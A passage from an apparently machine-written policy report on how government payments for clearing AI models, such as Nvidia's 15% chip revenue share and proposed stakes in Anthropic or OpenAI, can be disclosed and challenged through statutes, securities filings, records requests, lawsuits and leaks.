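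Under 31 U.S.C. 3113, the Treasury can accept shares as a gift only on the condition that it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt. Under 15 U.S.C. 1522, the Commerce Department can accept gifts that support its work and spend the proceeds on that work. Neither law lets the government hold 5% of OpenAI for decades and pay Americans a dividend, so the fund that Sam Altman reportedly wanted would need an act of Congress.

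A gift to Commerce would also be a problem because CAISI is part of the department. If a developer gave Commerce shares while CAISI was testing its model, the department could end up using the developer's stock to pay the testers. If any official had mentioned the model's release while discussing the gift, the developer could later argue that the shares were never a gift and ask for them back.

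## How payment terms are disclosed and challenged

A rival developer or a shareholder can challenge a payment for clearance only after finding out about it. How easily they can find out depends mostly on the form of the payment. Agencies publish the exact amounts of ordinary fees, but a share of sales that officials request in a meeting may stay private until a reporter hears of it or a witness testifies about it.

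### Statutes, fee schedules and rulemaking notices

A fee statute normally identifies who pays, what the money is for and who receives it, and a fee schedule adds the amount. A rulemaking notice also shows how the agency calculated the fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, proposes its fees each year, takes comments and explains how it reached its hourly rate, so anyone who wants to sue over the rate has the agency's reasoning in writing.

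These documents leave out what each company pays, including any waivers and in-kind contributions. A statute can also leave out the price, as New York's RAISE Act does.

Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment rules, so Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models in June without first publishing a proposal. Charging money this way is harder because the general fee statute requires a regulation. A company asked for money without one has good reason to doubt that it owes anything.

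### Nvidia's reports on the 15% share

On an August 2025 earnings call, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% of H20 revenue but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia used almost the same words in its quarterly filing and added that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences, according to a passage quoted by the news outlet Capital Brief. Nvidia also warned that "any request for a percentage of the revenue" could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

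Investors therefore learned the rate, what it applied to, and that no rule had been published. The quoted passages do not include Nvidia's answer to the officials. That answer became public in December 2026, when its general counsel testified that he had told them the company would not pay. Nvidia had reasons to be vague in 2025, because announcing a refusal might have annoyed the people who controlled its licences, and promising to pay might have looked like an admission that the charge was lawful.

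Nvidia's later filings are mostly useful for estimating how much money was at stake. The company reported about $50 million of H20 sales by November 2025 and about $60 million in the first half of 2026. A 15% share of the $60 million would be about $9 million. By then, the passage on licences dealt with the H200 and the tariff, and it did not repeat the expectation of a 15% share.

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, and assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, slightly more than the forecast's margin of error. An outsider can use these figures to estimate the most Nvidia could have paid in tariffs, but not to find the amount it paid.

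### When investors must be told

Nvidia can leave out a figure like that because American securities law mostly requires companies to disclose *material* information. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its likely size.

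Accountants often start with a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of the relevant figure is not material. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned companies not to rely on this rule alone. A smaller error can be material if it hides an unlawful transaction or turns a reported loss into a profit.

| Payment | Compared with the company's size | Probably material? |
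| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.13 million review fee, Anthropic | 0.007% of quarterly revenue | No |
| $9 million for the H20 licences, Nvidia | 0.02% of one quarter's revenue in 2025 | Not by size, but perhaps because of the legal doubts |
| Tariff of up to $600 million on one quarter's chips, Nvidia | Under 1% of the previous quarter's adjusted operating profit | Not by size |
| 15% of all sales, Anthropic | All of its adjusted operating profit | Yes |
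| Free 5% stake, Anthropic | $75 billion at the listing price | Yes |

The test protects investors, so it works badly for citizens who want to know whether their government is selling permissions. A $600 million payment matters to the public whoever makes it, but a company as large as Nvidia could reasonably treat it as an ordinary cost of making chips.

Talks about a possible payment are harder to classify. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of giving the government a $75 billion stake, the expected cost to its shareholders would be $7.5 billion, which is hard to call unimportant. Very preliminary talks might be much less likely to lead to a payment.

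A listed company does not always have to disclose even a material fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but the rule does cover half-truths. A company would therefore take a serious legal risk if it warned that officials "might" ask for a share of revenue when they had already asked.

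A signed deal is usually easier to trace than an unwritten understanding, which gives a company no contract to file. A listed company has four business days to report a material agreement outside its ordinary business, and Intel reported its share agreement with the Commerce Department this way in August 2025. The company may redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential.

### Anthropic's registration statement

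A company that lists its shares faces a stricter rule, because investors can sue if its registration statement omits a material fact it should have included. Anthropic filed its statement on October 26, 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. The covers of both documents carry the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so investors depend heavily on the threat of lawsuits to keep the company's disclosures accurate and complete.

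About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks to its business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors about the June export restrictions and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

Anthropic also cited the White House's review framework and the possible return of export controls, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company thought its public positions on AI could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", including selectively applied rules and enforcement that similar rivals might not face.

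Those warnings cover the main ways a review could hurt Anthropic without any payment, such as lost sales and a damaged reputation. They would be a poor substitute for disclosing a charge, because an investor who knows that regulators may be hostile still can't tell whether the company owes them 1% or 15% of its revenue, or for how long.

If Anthropic had agreed before its listing to pay 15% of its sales for clearance, leaving that out of its disclosures would have been extremely risky. The lack of any such disclosure is therefore some evidence that no such agreement existed in October. It is much weaker evidence against a small payment, and no evidence against a payment agreed later.

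#### Shares and control

Anthropic's critics seem to disagree about whether it warned investors that the government might take over the company. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the filing. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks Anthropic may have omitted one version of that risk, in which the government takes control without buying most of the stock.

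In an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, the government would have to pay about $102 million for a 51% stake. At Anthropic it could try to take only two shares: the founders' Class F share, which carries a majority of the general vote, and the Class T share, which lets its holder appoint most of the board. Neither has any claim on the company's value. The Constitution would still require fair compensation because control has value, but Porcaro thinks the price could be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking in its listing. He admits that a court might be sceptical and a seizure may be unlikely soon.

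Both accounts can be right if Anthropic warned about nationalisation in general but not about this cheaper route. The example shows that investors need to know a government stake's voting rights as well as its dollar value.

Listed companies have to name anyone they know to own more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a government holding only non-voting Class N shares could stay off that list. The transfer would still be hard to hide entirely, because a 5% stake would require issuing so many new shares.

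### Congress, records requests, lawsuits and leaks

Congressional committees have produced the best evidence on the chip payments. Under export law, Commerce must give licensing records to a responsible committee if its chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee can publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Committees can also question witnesses under oath, which is how Nvidia's refusal to pay became public.

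The five senators who wrote to the administration in August about the review framework apparently did not ask about money. They could have asked for a list of every payment, gift or offer of shares from a developer whose model was under review. They also had no means of forcing an answer, because they were minority-party members writing a letter.

Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, after which the requester can sue. The Act is of little use for export licences, because Congress generally protects applications from public release. The Act also does not cover the president's closest advisers.

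For AI reviews, officials could cite exemptions for classified information, internal deliberations and confidential business information. The business exemption should be harder to use for a price the government sets itself, because the exemption protects information an agency obtains from someone else. In *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected this exemption for records of the central bank's emergency loans because it found that the bank had generated the information. But courts have sometimes let agencies withhold prices that contractors submitted in bids, and a developer's offer of 5% might look more like a bid.

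Lawsuits can compel the release of documents and sworn statements that a records request would miss. A San Jose software company, Legion LegalTech, filed a federal complaint after its Canadian developers lost access to Fable, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The company argues that the government had no authority over models that customers use remotely. The case could make officials explain the June directive in writing, but they would have to address payment only if it was relevant to the dispute. The government could also seek dismissal because the restriction has ended.

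Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask for its internal records, as two Nvidia stockholders have done. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its new shareholders have a similar right. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal material such as board minutes. An official's remark to a company lawyer may never come up at a board meeting, and shareholders may have to keep the records they get confidential.

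Leaks are often the fastest way for payment terms to become public. Reporters revealed the 15% chip deal, the summer's equity talks and OpenAI's reported offer of 5% before the government had announced any of them. Business Standard carried Reuters' account of Anthropic's prospectus on October 2, more than three weeks before the prospectus became public.

The prospectus was easy to check once Anthropic filed it, but a report about private talks may stay unconfirmed for a year or more, and may be wrong. For example, the August 2025 report that the chipmakers had agreed to pay 15% conflicts with the sworn account of Nvidia's general counsel. The report's source may have believed there was an agreement, or may have wanted others to believe there was one.

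### The unpublished review framework

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the White House met Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia, on August 4, and that those present agreed to the review arrangement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft of the framework. A person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

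Smaller developers are worried about their business as well as about openness. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, and companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit an open model for review. Some people think this helps those companies because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved". Even if a review is free, a small company needs to know whether it can get one and how many engineers it would need for 30 days.

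*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in early September to publish the framework. The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. They argued that keeping the framework secret strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what it says. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

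The letter had little effect. Conner wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear who had access to it. The records lawsuit had not led to the release of the key documents by early November either. A judge could still order their release, though officials would have a strong argument for withholding anything properly classified.

None of this is evidence of a hidden fee, because the administration would have the same reasons to keep the tests secret if every review were free. Nolan's sources described the framework's deadlines, secure facilities and limits on employees' access to a model during review, but she doesn't mention any payment.

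#### What needs to be secret

Some of those reasons are good. Details of a hacking test could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold for coverage might train its model to score just below it.

Developers also have reasons to want confidentiality. They do not want competitors to know what they have submitted or when they plan to release it. Testers may find a weakness that the developer has not fixed yet. For a listed company, news of a bad test could move the share price before anyone has confirmed the result.

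The need to protect trade secrets and security information doesn't justify hiding the fee. The FDA publishes its exact application fee while protecting drug companies' trade secrets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its hourly rate without publishing plants' security plans. The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and a sentence setting a fee should be easy to separate from a description of a cyber test.

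Hourly bills are the main difficulty in disclosing payment terms. A bill for 10,000 hours, when most reviews take 3,000, would suggest that the testers had found something. The agency could publish the hourly rate in advance and wait until some months after the model's release, when the total would reveal less, to publish it.

### Proposed disclosure rules

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to make that power subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law the president used, so that a president couldn't avoid them by relying on export controls again.

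The three safeguards would help different people. Court review would mainly help a developer whose model the government had blocked. Disclosure would also help its competitors, who can't object to a payment they don't know about. A congressional override would be slow, and the president could normally veto it, so it would work best against a restriction that both parties disliked.

The Center for American Progress also worries about favours that need not involve a payment from the developer. A president could secretly give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. A register of developers' payments would not record either favour. Congress would need to separately require officials to publish the list of trusted partners and disclose their own investments.

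Its proposal does not specify what a payment disclosure should contain. An outsider would need at least the six facts below to judge whether a payment was linked to clearance. The last column applies them to what Nvidia told investors about the H20 in August 2025.

| Fact | What to publish | Nvidia's account of the 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payer | The developer, and any affiliate paying for it | Nvidia |
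| Amount | The sum or rate, including shares, voting rights and contributions in kind | 15%; no sum, because it had shipped nothing |
| Base | Hours of review, sales, profit or another quantity | Revenue from licensed H20 sales |
| Recipient | The agency and account, or any third party that officials named | The US government, with no agency or account |
| Legal authority | The statute and regulation | No published regulation |
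| Date relative to clearance | When officials first asked, when the company agreed and paid, and when clearance came | Licences granted in August 2025; no date for payment |

The payment base shows whether the government earns more by approving a model. The dates and legal authority help show whether the company had to pay before it could be cleared. The authority and recipient show which offices were involved, though a good notice would also name the officials who signed the payment and the clearance. Listing third parties would cover requests like the one Huang described for Trump's ballroom.

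A hypothetical notice might show that a developer paid a testing agency $1,132,320 on submission, for 3,360 hours at a published rate of $337, and received clearance five weeks later. An outsider could check the multiplication and see that the developer would have owed the same amount if clearance had been refused. Suppose the notice instead recorded a free transfer of 5% of the company's stock three weeks before clearance and cited no statute. A competitor, a shareholder or a congressional committee could use it to work out which meetings to ask about, although it would not prove that the stock was exchanged for clearance.

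Developers that pay nothing would also need to file. Otherwise, when there is no notice, an outsider could not tell whether the review was free or the developer had failed to file. The August framework has this problem.
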